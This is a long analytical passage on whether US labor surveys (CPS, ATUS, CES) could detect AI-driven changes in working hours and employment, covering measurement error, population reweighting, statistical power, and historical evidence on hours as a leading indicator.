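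Robinson and his colleagues also noticed that people who reported very long weeks overstated them most. Reporting mistakes would produce this pattern even if long hours had no effect on honesty or memory. Someone who works 45 hours and carelessly says 60 ends up in the group reporting 60 hours, while someone who works 60 and says 45 is not counted in it. The pattern shows that people make mistakes, but not that people who really work long hours exaggerate more.

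The average error in reported hours can be small even when some groups make large errors. In their 2010 paper, Frazis and Stewart found that college graduates overstated their hours by nearly three a week per job, while most other groups were close to correct. Many of the workers most exposed to AI are graduates. A constant overstatement wouldn't hide a change in hours, but if graduates tend to report what they think of as a normal week, they might keep reporting it for a while after their hours had fallen.

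The CPS also undercounts second jobs. IZA World of Labor puts the share of workers with more than one job at 5 to 6 percent in the CPS and 10 to 11 percent in the time-use survey, probably because the person answering the CPS for a household may not know about a partner's few hours of tutoring. If people who lose salaried hours replace them with small side jobs, the CPS will miss some of that work.

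### An untypical week

The Bureau chose the week of the 12th to avoid holidays, which makes months easier to compare but means that the CPS measures an unusually busy week. In the diaries Frazis and Stewart studied, people worked about 1.5 hours more in those weeks than in other weeks of the month. Holidays account for about a third of the difference, according to IZA World of Labor.

Multiplying hours worked in the survey week by 52 therefore overstates a year's work. Based on the diary figures in the table above, the error would be about 1.2 hours a week, or 62 hours a year. People in that sample also understated their survey-week hours by about the same amount, so the two errors canceled out, but other samples don't show this understatement.

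A constant bias does little harm to month-to-month comparisons. It would matter more if people took the time AI saves them in particular weeks. An employee who uses that time to leave early before long weekends, or to take two extra weeks off around Christmas, might work as much as before in the week of the 12th. The CPS would then show no change in hours, while time diaries, which cover nearly every day of the year, could show one.

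### Who leaves the participation rate

People who leave the labor force lower the participation rate because they still count in the adult population. Someone who moves abroad, enters a nursing home or joins the armed forces no longer counts in that population, which lowers the rate very slightly if they had a job and raises it if they were retired.

In October 2026, 105.0 million people were outside the American labor force, and only about 6 percent of them said they wanted a job. Workers who had given up because of AI would be a small addition to a group made up mainly of retired people, students and people with family duties. The CPS can help find them because it interviews the same addresses for four months, stops for eight months, then interviews them for four more. Researchers can link these interviews to see what people who have left the labor force were doing a year earlier.

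The overall participation rate depends on the population's age mix because participation varies so much with age. In a country with 80 adults under 65, of whom 75 percent participate, and 20 older adults, of whom 20 percent do, the labor force is 60 plus 4, so the participation rate is 64 percent. If two of the younger adults turn 65 and each age group's rate stays the same, the overall rate falls to 62.9 percent.

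Economists often avoid this problem by looking only at ages 25 to 54, the prime working years. In January 2026, Employ America, a research group that follows the labor market, reported that participation at those ages was the highest in nearly 25 years. (The Bureau revised that month's figures in March.) The overall rate looked worse because it included the growing number of retired people.

The prime-age rate isn't ideal for studying AI's effects, however, because it leaves out the 22-to-24-year-olds whom firms may have stopped hiring and the people in their late fifties who might retire early. Narrower age bands would include both groups, but they vary more from month to month. The teenage participation rate, for example, rose from 34.9 percent in July 2026 to 37.0 percent in September, and the rise is hard to attribute to any one cause.

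### The million workers who didn't leave

The CPS measures rates by interviewing a sample, but converting those rates into numbers of people requires a population estimate. The CPS weights its respondents to match the Census Bureau's estimates by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. Each January the Census Bureau's latest estimate replaces the old one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't revise the earlier months, so several years of corrections appear as a single jump between December and January.

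These jumps can be very large. The official population usually grew by 120,000 to 220,000 a month over the past decade, but its last three January changes before 2026 were 1.12 million, −450,000 and 3.05 million, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year*.

The 2026 adjustment changed the total population very little and the labor force a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) applies the new weights to December 2025 to show the effect:

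| December 2025 | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Population aged 16 and over | 274.8 million | 274.6 million |
| Labor force | 170.7 million | 169.3 million |
| Outside the labor force | 104.1 million | 105.3 million |
| Participation rate | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The new estimates included fewer men, mostly aged 25 to 54, and more women, particularly over 65. Men in that age group are very likely to work and women over 65 are not, so the estimated labor force fell by 1.4 million even though nobody had quit a job. The unemployment rate stayed the same because the estimated number of job seekers hardly changed and the labor force estimate fell by less than 1 percent.

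This break explains a figure in news reports from December 2026. Rainey wrote that the labor force had shrunk by a million over the previous year, as the published numbers show. But Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, used a series that the Bureau had adjusted for the new population estimates and found that the labor force had grown by 337,000. The published labor force fell from 171.57 million in November 2025 to about 170.5 million a year later. Adding back the 1.4 million that the new weights removed turns that loss of almost 1.1 million into a gain of about 350,000, close to Berger's figure.

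The year before, the break raised the published figures instead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a rise of 3.27 million in the year to November 2025, including that January's jump, while Berger puts growth in the adjusted series at more than one million. The published figures therefore show a boom followed by a decline, while the adjusted ones show slowing growth. On this evidence, the slowdown is real enough to deserve an explanation.

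The same correction applies to the participation rate. The published rate fell from 62.5 percent in November 2025 to 61.9 percent in October 2026. The new weights, which reflect changes in the Census Bureau's estimates, account for about 0.4 points of that 0.6-point drop, so AI cannot explain the whole fall.

The adjusted series is an approximation too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* multiplies each month's official figure by two factors:

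adjusted figure = official figure × population factor × composition factor

The population factor is the new population estimate for that month divided by the old one. The composition factor reflects the change in the mix of ages and other groups. For the labor force, it is about 0.9925, a cut of 0.75 percent. The Bureau calculated it from December 2025 alone and applied it to every month back to April 2020, which assumes the mix was wrong by the same amount throughout. If the error grew over time, the adjusted series would be too low in the early years.

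The Bureau has not produced adjusted series for particular groups, so researchers who study groups such as young programmers have no official correction. They can reduce this problem by using rates within a narrow age band, where reweighting changes the mix of people less. The teenage participation rate fell by only 0.1 percentage points under the new weights, compared with 0.5 for all men aged 20 and over. New Census Bureau estimates are due within weeks, and Berger warns that they could still show that the labor force did shrink in 2026.

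### Labor force surveys in Europe

The United Kingdom and the members of the European Union run household labor force surveys that use the same basic categories as the CPS. Like the CPS, they also record the hours people actually worked, so a salaried employee's shorter week can show up in the data. Their interviews cover weeks throughout the year instead of one week a month, so they better capture time off around holidays. But the average can change when a holiday falls in a different quarter.

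Labor force surveys are the best source for comparing hours across countries. IZA World of Labor notes that the OECD advises against using the hours in national accounts for this, because countries calculate them so differently. The surveys still need some correction, since they tend to undercount weeks of vacation. In checks against time diaries, the British survey's hours were accurate overall and the Danish survey's differed only slightly.

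The main British employment rate covers ages 16 to 64 and the main EU rate covers ages 20 to 64, so a growing number of pensioners affects them less than it affects the American participation rate. But these rates also depend on people answering the surveys. In October 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its usual Labour Force Survey estimates for several months because too few households were responding.

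## How late do the figures arrive, and how small a change can they show?

On June 25, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) for 2025. By then, the newest diaries were about six months old and the oldest almost eighteen months. The Bureau's jobs report for November 2026 came out on December 4, about three weeks after the week its household survey covered.

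The main American series differ widely in both speed and precision:

| Series | Period covered | First figures | Sample | Response | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATUS | Calendar year | Late June of the next year | About 6,100 people in 2025 | 35.7% in 2021–23 | Not routine |
| CPS unemployment and participation | Week containing the 12th | Usually the first Friday of the next month | 60,000 eligible households a month | 64% in November 2025 | New seasonal adjustment once a year |
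| CES hours | Pay period containing the 12th | Same day as the CPS | 119,000 employers with 622,000 worksites | About 60% of reports in by the first release, 90% by the third | In each of the next two months, then yearly |
| Productivity program's hours | Quarter | Five to six weeks after the quarter ends | Combines the CES with other surveys | – | About a month later, then as the source data change |
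| Unemployment insurance claims | Week ending Saturday | The following Thursday | Every claim filed | – | The following week |

Unemployment insurance claims are published soonest and have no sampling error, since the states count every application. But they miss shorter workweeks and most people looking for a first job.

### How long a change in the diaries would take to appear

If AI began to shorten working days in January 2026, that year's diaries would not show it until their release, due in mid-2027. By then the Bureau would have published 17 monthly jobs reports covering the months since January 2026. The ATUS data include quarterly figures, but the Bureau releases them only once a year, with the annual ones.

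The Bureau of Labor Statistics cautions that the survey's "employment data are not intended for analysis of current employment trends" because of the much smaller sample and the long delay. The caution is about counting who has a job, but both reasons apply equally to the hours recorded in the diaries.

### Early figures that change

The CES is quick partly because the Bureau doesn't wait for every employer to reply. According to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by GAO, the agency that audits the government for Congress, the Bureau collects reports until the Monday before the release and adds late ones to the next two releases. In 2024, responses rose from about 60 percent in the first release to about 90 percent in the third.

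Each February the Bureau also corrects the job counts using unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97 percent of employment. The estimate of job growth in July 2023 shows how much a single month can move:

| Published in | Job growth in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 187,000 |
| September 2023 | 157,000 |
| October 2023 | 236,000 |
| February 2024 | 184,000 |
| February 2025 | 148,000 |

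Revisions can also change how the last few months look. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the Bureau cut its job estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. Most of that came from September, whose gain shrank from 60,000 to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

The Bureau also revises its estimate of the average workweek in the following two months. The yearly check against insurance records is less useful for correcting hours, because in most states those records cover jobs and wages but not hours. If employers misreport the workweek, the Bureau has no complete count to correct it with.

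The Bureau doesn't add late replies to the CPS, so the survey's monthly rates change little after publication. The main break in the series comes in January, when the population estimates change.

### Fewer people answer

The number of ATUS interviews has fallen by about 40 percent in less than a decade. The figures up to 2023 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' applications to continue the survey, starting with *ATUS 1220-0175 Supporting Statement B* (2019), and the 2024 figure comes from Fortune's *How Americans spend their time* (2025).

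| Year | Response rate | Interviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–18 | 45.1% | About 10,700 |
| 2019 | 40.1% | About 9,400 |
| 2021–23 | 35.7% | About 8,500 |
| 2024 | – | About 7,700 |
| 2025 | – | About 6,100 |

The first three interview counts are what the Bureau expected from those response rates. The 2016–18 count includes about 500 interviews a year that the Bureau later discards as too incomplete, while the 2021–23 count excludes such interviews. If the number of eligible people has stayed at about 1,990 a month, the 2024 figure means about a third of them took part.

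The CPS has the same problem on a larger scale. Its response rate fell to 64 percent in November 2025, the lowest in recent history, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys*. That month's interviews followed a government shutdown, which may have lowered the rate further, but it had been falling since at least 2015.

A low response rate makes estimates noisier, but it biases them only if the people who answer differ from those who don't. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that response rates are a poor guide to this bias. GAO reports that agency studies found only limited effects on the accuracy of the CPS. The Bureau has not released its assessments of the CES.

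People who work long hours may be harder to reach by phone. The Bureau weights ATUS respondents to match the population by age, sex, race, education and household type, but not by hours. If the response rate of people with long hours fell faster than everyone else's, average working time would fall in the data even though nobody was working less, and an analyst could easily mistake this for an effect of AI.

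### The missing weeks of 2025

The federal shutdown in the autumn of 2025 left the ATUS without diaries for the 43 days from September 30 to November 11. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026) also has no CPS unemployment rate for October 2025, so nobody can compare the October 2026 rate with the one a year earlier.

The missing days explain only part of the fall in ATUS interviews. Even with 43 days lost, the survey would have completed about 6,800 interviews at its 2024 pace, but it completed 6,100. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* gives another cause. The Bureau did not extend the usual eight weeks of calls, so people whose eight weeks overlapped the shutdown had fewer chances to answer. Their response rate was low even though interviewers worked extra hours.

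To fill the gap, the Bureau uses the diaries from November 12 to December 30 to represent the whole quarter. Each of those 49 days counts almost twice, because the quarter has 92. They include Thanksgiving and Christmas, when few people work. If people worked about as much on these two holidays as on an average weekend day or holiday, the extra weight would lower average working time by a little under one minute per person per day. That is small, but the effect of AI on working time may be almost as small.

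The Bureau says that time use has historically varied little with the seasons but that it can't quantify the shutdown's effect. The diaries also can't show what furloughed federal workers did with their time.

### How large a change the diaries can detect

A survey's standard error measures how far its estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that the survey would usually distinguish from chance. For two years with samples of the same size, it is:

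minimum detectable change = 2.49 × √2 × standard error

The formula includes √2 because both years' estimates contain error. The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, which comes from the Bureau's usual 90 percent confidence level, and 0.84, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. Multiplying 2.49 by √2 makes the minimum detectable change about 3.5 times the standard error.

The calculations that follow are original estimates and not Bureau figures. They start from the most recent standard error available for working time in the ATUS, which the Bureau gave for 2017. It was 1.6 percent of the average for work and work-related activities, when the survey had about 10,150 usable interviews. The standard error grows as the sample shrinks, in proportion to the square root:

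1.6% × √(10,150 ÷ 6,100) ≈ 2.1%

Multiplying by 3.5 gives a minimum detectable change of about 7 percent. The survey would have a good chance of detecting a drop in hours only if people aged 15 and over worked at least 7 percent less than the year before, or about 1.7 hours less per person per week.

That average includes people without jobs, so it also moves when employment changes. To look only at the hours of employed people, assume that 60 percent of the 6,100 diaries, or 3,660, came from people with jobs. Two more assumptions are necessary:

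- Working time varies between diaries with a standard deviation of 4.3 hours a day. On an average day, about a third of employed people don't work at all and the rest average 7.66 hours, which on its own produces a standard deviation of 3.6 hours. Differences in the length of the working day add the rest.
- The design effect is 1.6, meaning that the variance is 1.6 times what a simple random sample of the same size would give, mainly because some diaries count for more than others. The Bureau's 2017 figure implies a design effect of about 1.5.

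The standard error is then 4.3 × √(1.6 ÷ 3,660), or 0.09 hours a day, which is 0.63 hours a week. The minimum detectable change is therefore 2.2 hours a week, about 6 percent of the average working week in the diaries. For a group that makes up a quarter of all workers, such as those in the occupations most exposed to AI, the smaller sample doubles the minimum detectable change to 4.4 hours.

Estimates of how much time AI saves are much smaller than this. Using a survey from late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI saved its users 5.4 percent of their working hours, or 1.4 percent of the hours of all workers. If people had worked less by the full amount of time they saved, average weekly hours in the diaries would have fallen by about half an hour. The ATUS would show a statistically significant fall about 14 percent of the time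 after a drop of that size, compared with 5 percent of the time if hours had not changed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS Latest Numbers* gives employed people's average working time as 4.95 hours a day in 2024, and the 2025 results work out to about 5.02. The rise of about half an hour a week is as large as the estimated time savings from AI, but in the opposite direction. A change this small could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that AI is making people work more or that it isn't saving them time.

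The survey is more likely to detect a change in idle time at the workplace, which varies much less between people than working time does. Burda and colleagues found an average of 34 minutes a day in earlier diaries. With an assumed standard deviation of 55 minutes and about 1,400 diaries a year from people who went to their workplace, the minimum detectable change is between six and seven minutes a day. In the earlier example, AI frees three hours for 5 percent of employees. The survey would probably detect the resulting nine-minute rise in average idle time if those employees report all of it, but not the three-minute rise if they report a third.

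### What pooling years would gain

Researchers often combine several years of diaries to get a larger sample. This table keeps the 2025 sample size and assumes that AI begins to reduce hours in 2026:

| Comparison | All workers | A quarter of workers | Results available |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year with the year before | 2.2 hours a week | 4.4 hours a week | Mid-2027 |
| Two years with the two before | 1.6 | 3.1 | Mid-2028 |
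| Three years with the three before | 1.3 | 2.6 | Mid-2029 |
| One year with the five before | 1.7 | 3.4 | Mid-2027 |

Waiting until mid-2029 to pool three years of data would cut the smallest detectable change by about 40 percent, but the result would come too late to be an early warning. Pooling also understates a change that grows over time. Suppose the average workweek falls by half an hour in 2026 and by another half hour in each of the next two years. By 2028 people would be working 1.5 hours less a week, but the three-year average would be only one hour lower, which is below the 1.3 hours that the pooled data could reliably detect.

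Pooling only the earlier years is better because it doesn't delay the results. Researchers could detect a drop of 1.7 hours in the 2026 diaries if they compared them with five earlier years instead of one. Adding more earlier years would help little, because the error in the 2026 figure alone keeps the minimum detectable change above about 1.6 hours.

A baseline of 2021 to 2025 includes the end of the pandemic and the first three years of ChatGPT, so it may already contain part of any effect of AI. A baseline of 2015 to 2019 avoids both problems and has larger samples, but a comparison with it would also pick up everything else that has changed since, including the spread of remote work.

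### Unemployment and participation

The CPS is much more precise than the ATUS, but it can still miss small changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the smallest change in each CPS rate that counts as statistically significant. For the unemployment rate, that is 0.21 percentage points in a month, according to *Why a +0.1 percentage point over-the-month difference in the unemployment rate*. Between January 2024 and March 2026, only the changes in February and July 2024 were that large. The fall from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 would not qualify, since rates that round to those figures are less than 0.2 points apart.

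The participation rate has to change by at least 0.36 percentage points over a year for the change to be statistically significant. It fell by 0.62 points between March 2025 and March 2026, but new population estimates accounted for 0.4 points of that, and the remaining 0.22 points could be chance.

The minimum detectable change is larger than these thresholds, because a true change as large as the threshold would pass it only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the change must be about 1.5 times the threshold, or 0.32 percentage points for unemployment over a month and 0.54 points for participation over a year. Given the October 2026 population, 0.54 points is about 1.5 million people.

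The participation rate for people aged 25 to 54 avoids much of the effect of retirement, but it is based on a smaller sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Understanding Standard Errors (SEs) and Confidence Intervals* gives its standard error as 0.27 points for men and 0.34 points for women. Because the CPS interviews the same households repeatedly over 16 months, the Bureau says these standard errors can be used to compare two months only if they are at least 17 months apart. For two such months, the minimum detectable change is about 1.0 point for men and 1.2 points for women.

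### Weekly hours in the monthly surveys

The Bureau doesn't publish standard errors for average hours in the CPS. *Standard Errors of Nonstandard Estimates in the Current Population Survey* (Heyde and McIllece, 2024) describes a model for them that was still in development, partly because extreme values from the pandemic had disrupted similar models. A rough estimate can start from the number of workers surveyed. With a 64 percent response rate, the CPS reaches about 38,400 households a month. If each has two people aged 16 or over, and 59 percent of them are employed, the sample includes about 45,000 workers.

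Assume that weekly hours have a standard deviation of 13 and that the design effect is again 1.6. The minimum detectable change between one month and the same month a year earlier is then about 16 minutes a week:

| Group | ATUS, one year with the year before | CPS, one month with the same month a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 2.2 hours a week | 16 minutes a week |
| A quarter of workers | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
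| Workers aged 20–24 in the most exposed quarter of jobs | About 15 hours | About 1.8 hours |

The third group is about 2 percent of all workers, or roughly 80 ATUS diaries a year. A change of 15 hours a week would be about 40 percent of a full-time job, so the ATUS is close to useless for tracking working time in the group with the strongest evidence of an AI effect. Because the two CPS samples share some households, the true CPS figures are probably a little lower than those in the table.

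CPS data averaged over a whole year would be more precise still, but the gain would be smaller than twelve times as many interviews would suggest, because the same household can appear in up to four months of a year. The minimum detectable change for all workers would be between 5 and 10 minutes a week. The half hour implied by Bick and his colleagues' estimate would therefore be detectable in the CPS if all of it came off people's workweeks.

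In practice the CPS is less sensitive than this, because the calculation covers only sampling error. A storm or holiday near the survey week can change hours by more than 16 minutes, and an employee who finishes early but stays at her desk will probably still report a full week. Comparing exposed workers with others helps correct for weather and holidays, which affect both groups, but not for idle time reported as work.

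The CES has by far the largest sample, but its main hours figure is coarse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the average workweek to a tenth of an hour, or six minutes. At 34.4 hours, one tenth is 0.3 percent of all private-sector hours, as much work as about 400,000 jobs provide. The Bureau's *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives a margin of error of 122,000 jobs for the monthly change in employment, less than a third of that amount. Yet if employers cut 400,000 jobs' worth of work by shortening hours, the published workweek would fall by only one tenth, a change that happens often and that few people would take as a warning.

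## Do employers cut hours before they cut jobs?

Economists have long treated small changes in the factory workweek as a warning. The workweek has been on the list of leading indicators, the series that usually turn before the economy does, since Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns drew up the first list in 1938 (Tito 2019, *Weekly Hours, Overtime, and Employment of Manufacturing Production Workers*). But the evidence comes from recessions, when firms expect their customers to return. If AI takes over a task for good, an employer has less reason to keep workers on shorter hours before cutting jobs.

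### Why overtime goes first

Suppose a factory's orders fall by 5 percent. If its managers lay people off, they lose experienced workers and may have to hire and train others when orders recover. Cutting overtime is quicker and easier to reverse. It also saves more per hour, because American employers generally have to pay hourly workers one and a half times their normal wage for hours beyond 40 a week.

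In *Why Do Hours Lead?*, a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gerhard Bry (1959) reports on conversations with about a dozen managers. Foremen usually decided on overtime according to the work in front of them. Senior managers set hiring policy, and they wanted months of evidence about orders, profits and the wider economy before they changed it. A foreman who had waited a long time for extra staff would not cancel his request because of a few quiet weeks, so a factory could cut overtime and still add workers.

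Union contracts added to the delay. Some required the firm to shorten everyone's day before it dismissed long-serving workers. Others let a worker whose job was ending take the job of someone with less seniority. The junior worker often had to train him first, so the firm briefly paid two people for one job.

Bry cautions that a dozen conversations give only an impression, but his statistics point the same way. Using figures for 20 manufacturing plants from 1947 to 1957, he matched 74 turning points in hours with turning points in employment. Hours turned first in 62 of these pairs.

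### How much warning the workweek gives

The NBER dates each recession from a peak in economic activity to a trough. Bry (1959), in *Average Weekly Hours and Related Activities*, compares those dates with the months in which manufacturing hours and employment turned. These are the results for peaks:

| Peak in the economy | Hours peaked | Employment peaked |
|---|---|---|
| May 1923 | 6 months earlier | 2 months later |
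| October 1926 | 11 months earlier | 9 months earlier |
| June 1929 | 4 months later | 1 month later |
| May 1937 | 2 months earlier | 2 months later |
| July 1953 | 7 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| Average | 4.4 months earlier | 1.4 months earlier |

On average, hours gave three months' more warning than employment. But they gave no warning of the Great Depression, the worst downturn in the table. The workweek kept getting longer for four months after the business cycle peaked in June 1929, or for two months if measured from August, the NBER's revised date for the peak.

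The timing was just as uneven across industries. Bry (1959), in *Average Weekly Hours in Major Manufacturing Industries*, matched 224 turning points in hours with turns in the economy. Hours turned before the economy in 161 cases, after it in 46 and in the same month in 17. The longest lead was 21 months. A fall in one industry's hours therefore could not show whether a recession was two months away or more than a year.

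Tito's study covers the eight US recessions between 1957 and 2009. Six months before a typical peak, overtime in manufacturing was about 7 percent above its level at the peak and had started to fall. Weekly hours and employment moved by only a few percent, and employment turned later, especially in recoveries. But all three series tracked the economy most closely in the same quarter rather than ahead of it. Tito also combined hours, overtime and employment in detailed industries into a single index and tested it on three recessions outside the period used to build it. The index fell at the start of two of them, but well after the start of the 1990–91 recession.

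Hours have been a weaker signal outside factories, and most work exposed to AI is done outside factories. In *Introduction and Summary*, Bry (1959) could relate hours to the economy's turning points about two-thirds of the time in other industries, compared with 96 percent in manufacturing. The average lead was two months, compared with four in manufacturing. In wholesale trade, retail trade and services, the share of employees working more than 40 hours showed no clear cycle. His manufacturing figures also left out clerical staff, so they provide little evidence of how firms treat those workers.

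### False alarms

Hours often change direction without employment following. At Bry's 20 plants, a third of the turning points in hours had no match in employment.

The Conference Board, a business research group, tries to reduce this problem with an index that combines manufacturing hours with nine other series, such as new orders, stock prices and claims for unemployment benefits (*Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Edged Up in July*, 2026). The group says the index anticipates turning points in the economy by around seven months.

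Even the combined index can give long false alarms. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Increased in November* (2024) records the first monthly rise since February 2022, yet the NBER has dated no recession to that period. In the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index December 2025*, the index fell for the fifth month in a row, partly because manufacturing hours had shortened, and the group expected a weak start to 2026. By the third quarter, GDP was growing at an annual rate of 4.2 percent, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026). Hours are only one of the index's ten components, so they were not solely responsible for either episode.

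### Short-time work and sudden layoffs

Whether employers cut hours or jobs also depends on government policy. In the 1930s, President Hoover set up committees of industrialists to press for shorter workweeks, and President Roosevelt asked employers for sharp cuts in hours to spread work among more people. Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*, estimate that shorter hours accounted for between 50 and 90 percent of the fall in labor input in these periods.

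Benefits for laid-off workers can favor layoffs over shorter hours. Bry describes car workers in the recession of the late 1950s who preferred layoffs of junior staff to a shorter week for everyone. Unemployment insurance and extra payments under their contracts gave those laid off a fairly high income, and senior workers kept their full pay.

Germany relied heavily on shorter hours in 2008–09. Under its short-time work program, Kurzarbeit, an employer cuts hours and public unemployment insurance replaces part of the lost pay. About 1.5 million people were on short-time work at the peak in 2009. Many other employees had saved extra hours in working-time accounts during the boom and now used them up. The German economy shrank more than the American one, but its unemployment rate hardly rose, while the American rate doubled from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009.

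Short-time work explains only part of the difference. In *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (2011), Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt argue that German employers had also hired cautiously during the preceding boom, so they had fewer people to lay off.

Germany's short-time work program would probably do less to hide the effects of AI, because the law reserves ordinary short-time work for temporary losses of work. A firm that has permanently handed a task to AI would not qualify. A separate benefit supports workers for up to a year while they move out of jobs that are ending permanently.

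When the pandemic began, American employers cut jobs almost at once. They shed about 20.5 million in April 2020, the largest monthly loss on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, and the unemployment rate rose from 4.4 to 14.7 percent. An analyst who watched only the average private-sector workweek would have missed these losses, because it rose from 34.1 to 34.2 hours that month and reached 34.7 in May. Restaurants and shops, where many people work short weeks, had lost a large share of their staff, so the remaining jobs had longer hours on average. In Germany, by contrast, about 6 million people were on reduced hours under the short-time work program that April, and unemployment rose by less than two percentage points.

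### Where lost working time goes

In *Time Use during the Great Recession*, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2013) used ATUS diaries from 2003 to 2010 to study how Americans spent the time freed by layoffs and shorter weeks. Leisure and housework can also change over time for other reasons, so they compared states where paid work fell a lot with states where it fell less.

Akesaka (2014), in *労働時間と家庭生産・余暇時間の代替性について*, a Japanese review of the study, sets out the method. For each activity, such as housework, the economists estimated:

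change in time on the activity in a state = α − β × change in paid work in that state + error

Here α is the change common to all states, and β is the share of each lost hour of paid work that goes to the activity. The β values for all the activities add up to 1. These are the main estimates, converted to minutes:

| Activity | Extra minutes per hour of paid work lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
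| Leisure | 30.5 | 2.9 |
| Unpaid work at home | 18.1 | 2.1 |
| Childcare | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Looking for a job | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Other ways of earning money | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Everything else | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Aguiar and colleagues found that job search took up no more than 6 percent of the work time lost in the recession, which makes it a poor early sign of AI replacing labor. If AI cut paid work by an average of half an hour a week and people reacted as they did then, they would spend less than two minutes more a week looking for jobs and about 15 minutes more on leisure. Both changes are too small for the ATUS to detect in one year. The estimates also combine the effects of layoffs and shorter weeks, so they can't show whether employers cut hours before jobs.

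### When the work isn't coming back

Suppose a team of five claims processors has enough work for only four. Keeping the fifth costs the firm $1,500 a week. Laying one off costs $10,000 in severance, plus $20,000 to hire and train a replacement when the work returns. If the firm expects the work to return in three months, keeping the fifth processor costs about $19,500, less than the $30,000 for a layoff and a new hire.

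If AI has taken over the work permanently, the firm will never need to hire a replacement, so the layoff costs only $10,000 and pays for itself in less than seven weeks. The firm no longer has the usual reason to keep staff, so there is much less reason to expect a long period of short hours before layoffs begin.

A larger employer may not need layoffs. If 20 people leave a 100-person department each year, the department can cut five surplus jobs in about three months by not replacing people who leave. This avoids severance pay and causes less resentment, so slower hiring is a likely first response to AI in large offices.

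The savings from cutting overtime are also smaller in offices. A firm that pays an accountant a fixed salary saves nothing on her pay by sending her home at five instead of seven. Her week may still get shorter because she chooses to leave earlier, but not because the firm is cutting costs.

Uncertainty about AI could make firms slower to cut jobs. An insurer may not know whether its AI will handle unusual claims reliably, or whether lower prices will bring in new customers. Until it finds out, it has a reason to keep its staff, much like a factory waiting for orders, and cutting hours is easier to reverse than cutting jobs. Hours could therefore fall first while firms are trying out AI, even if the eventual change is permanent.

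In 1959, Bry considered whether automation would weaken the tendency of hours to turn before jobs. He thought it might make working time less flexible, because changing shifts is cumbersome in a plant that runs around the clock, but he still expected hours to turn first. He was writing about how automated plants would behave in a recession, not about job losses caused by machines.

### Do hours fall when technology improves?

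Macroeconomists have studied the related question of what happens to total hours after technology improves. In *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (1999), Jordi Galí separated changes in technology from other changes by assuming that only technology can permanently alter output per hour. A surge in demand may raise output per hour for a while because staff work harder, but the effect fades. Using postwar American data, he found that total hours fell after technology improved.

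If output per hour rises by 1 percent and firms sell no more than before, hours fall by about 1 percent. Galí argues that sales take time to grow because firms are slow to lower their prices.

Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball (2006), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology more directly. For each industry they estimated an equation of this form:

output growth = γ × growth in inputs + β × growth in hours per worker + technology growth

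Inputs are labor, capital and materials. The equation includes hours per worker because people and machines work harder in busy periods, which can look like better technology. The economists couldn't observe effort, but they reasoned that a firm short of labor would raise both effort and hours, so they used hours to estimate effort. After this adjustment, they found that when technology improved, firms at first used less labor and output changed little. It took several years for labor use to return to normal and for output to rise strongly.

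Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson (2003), in *What Happens After a Technology Shock?*, found that hours per person rise rather than fall after technology improves. Their result differs because they used the level of hours per person, assuming that it eventually returns to a stable average, as most standard economic models imply. Analyzing changes from one quarter to the next, which makes sense if hours can drift permanently up or down, produces a fall. They argued that their approach could also explain why the other method finds a fall. In a later paper, they reached the same conclusion using an earlier version of the technology series that Basu, Fernald and Kimball had built.

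Fernald replied in 2007 that the level of hours per person also reflects slow changes unrelated to the question. Productivity growth and hours per person both happened to be higher in some decades than in others, which can make better technology appear to raise hours. Once he allowed for breaks in productivity growth, hours fell with either method. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey found something similar in 2009 after adjusting hours for the age of the population and for government employment. Economists have not settled the dispute, but the evidence for an initial fall looks stronger after these corrections.

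Even if the finding is right, it gives only limited support for using hours as an early warning. These studies look mainly at total hours, so a fall could come entirely from lost jobs. They also cover all improvements in technology, while AI may replace some workers and raise demand for others.

Econbrowser points out that American labor market indicators still lagged behind output in the autumn of 2026. Based on Galí's estimates, we would expect this after a burst of new technology, but it could also happen if firms had kept more staff than they needed and worked them harder as sales picked up.

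### Where hours would move first

Hours are most likely to fall before jobs do in workplaces that pay by the hour, use overtime or variable shifts, and hand only part of each worker's job to AI. Call centers and billing offices are good examples. Freelancers' hours may also fall early, but only household surveys and time diaries would show it.

Slower hiring is likely to come first in salaried occupations with regular turnover and work that firms can easily divide among remaining staff, such as software development, accounting and consulting. The payroll evidence on workers aged 22 to 25 is consistent with this pattern. In these occupations, the time people take to find a job and the employment of recent graduates should change before the workweek does.

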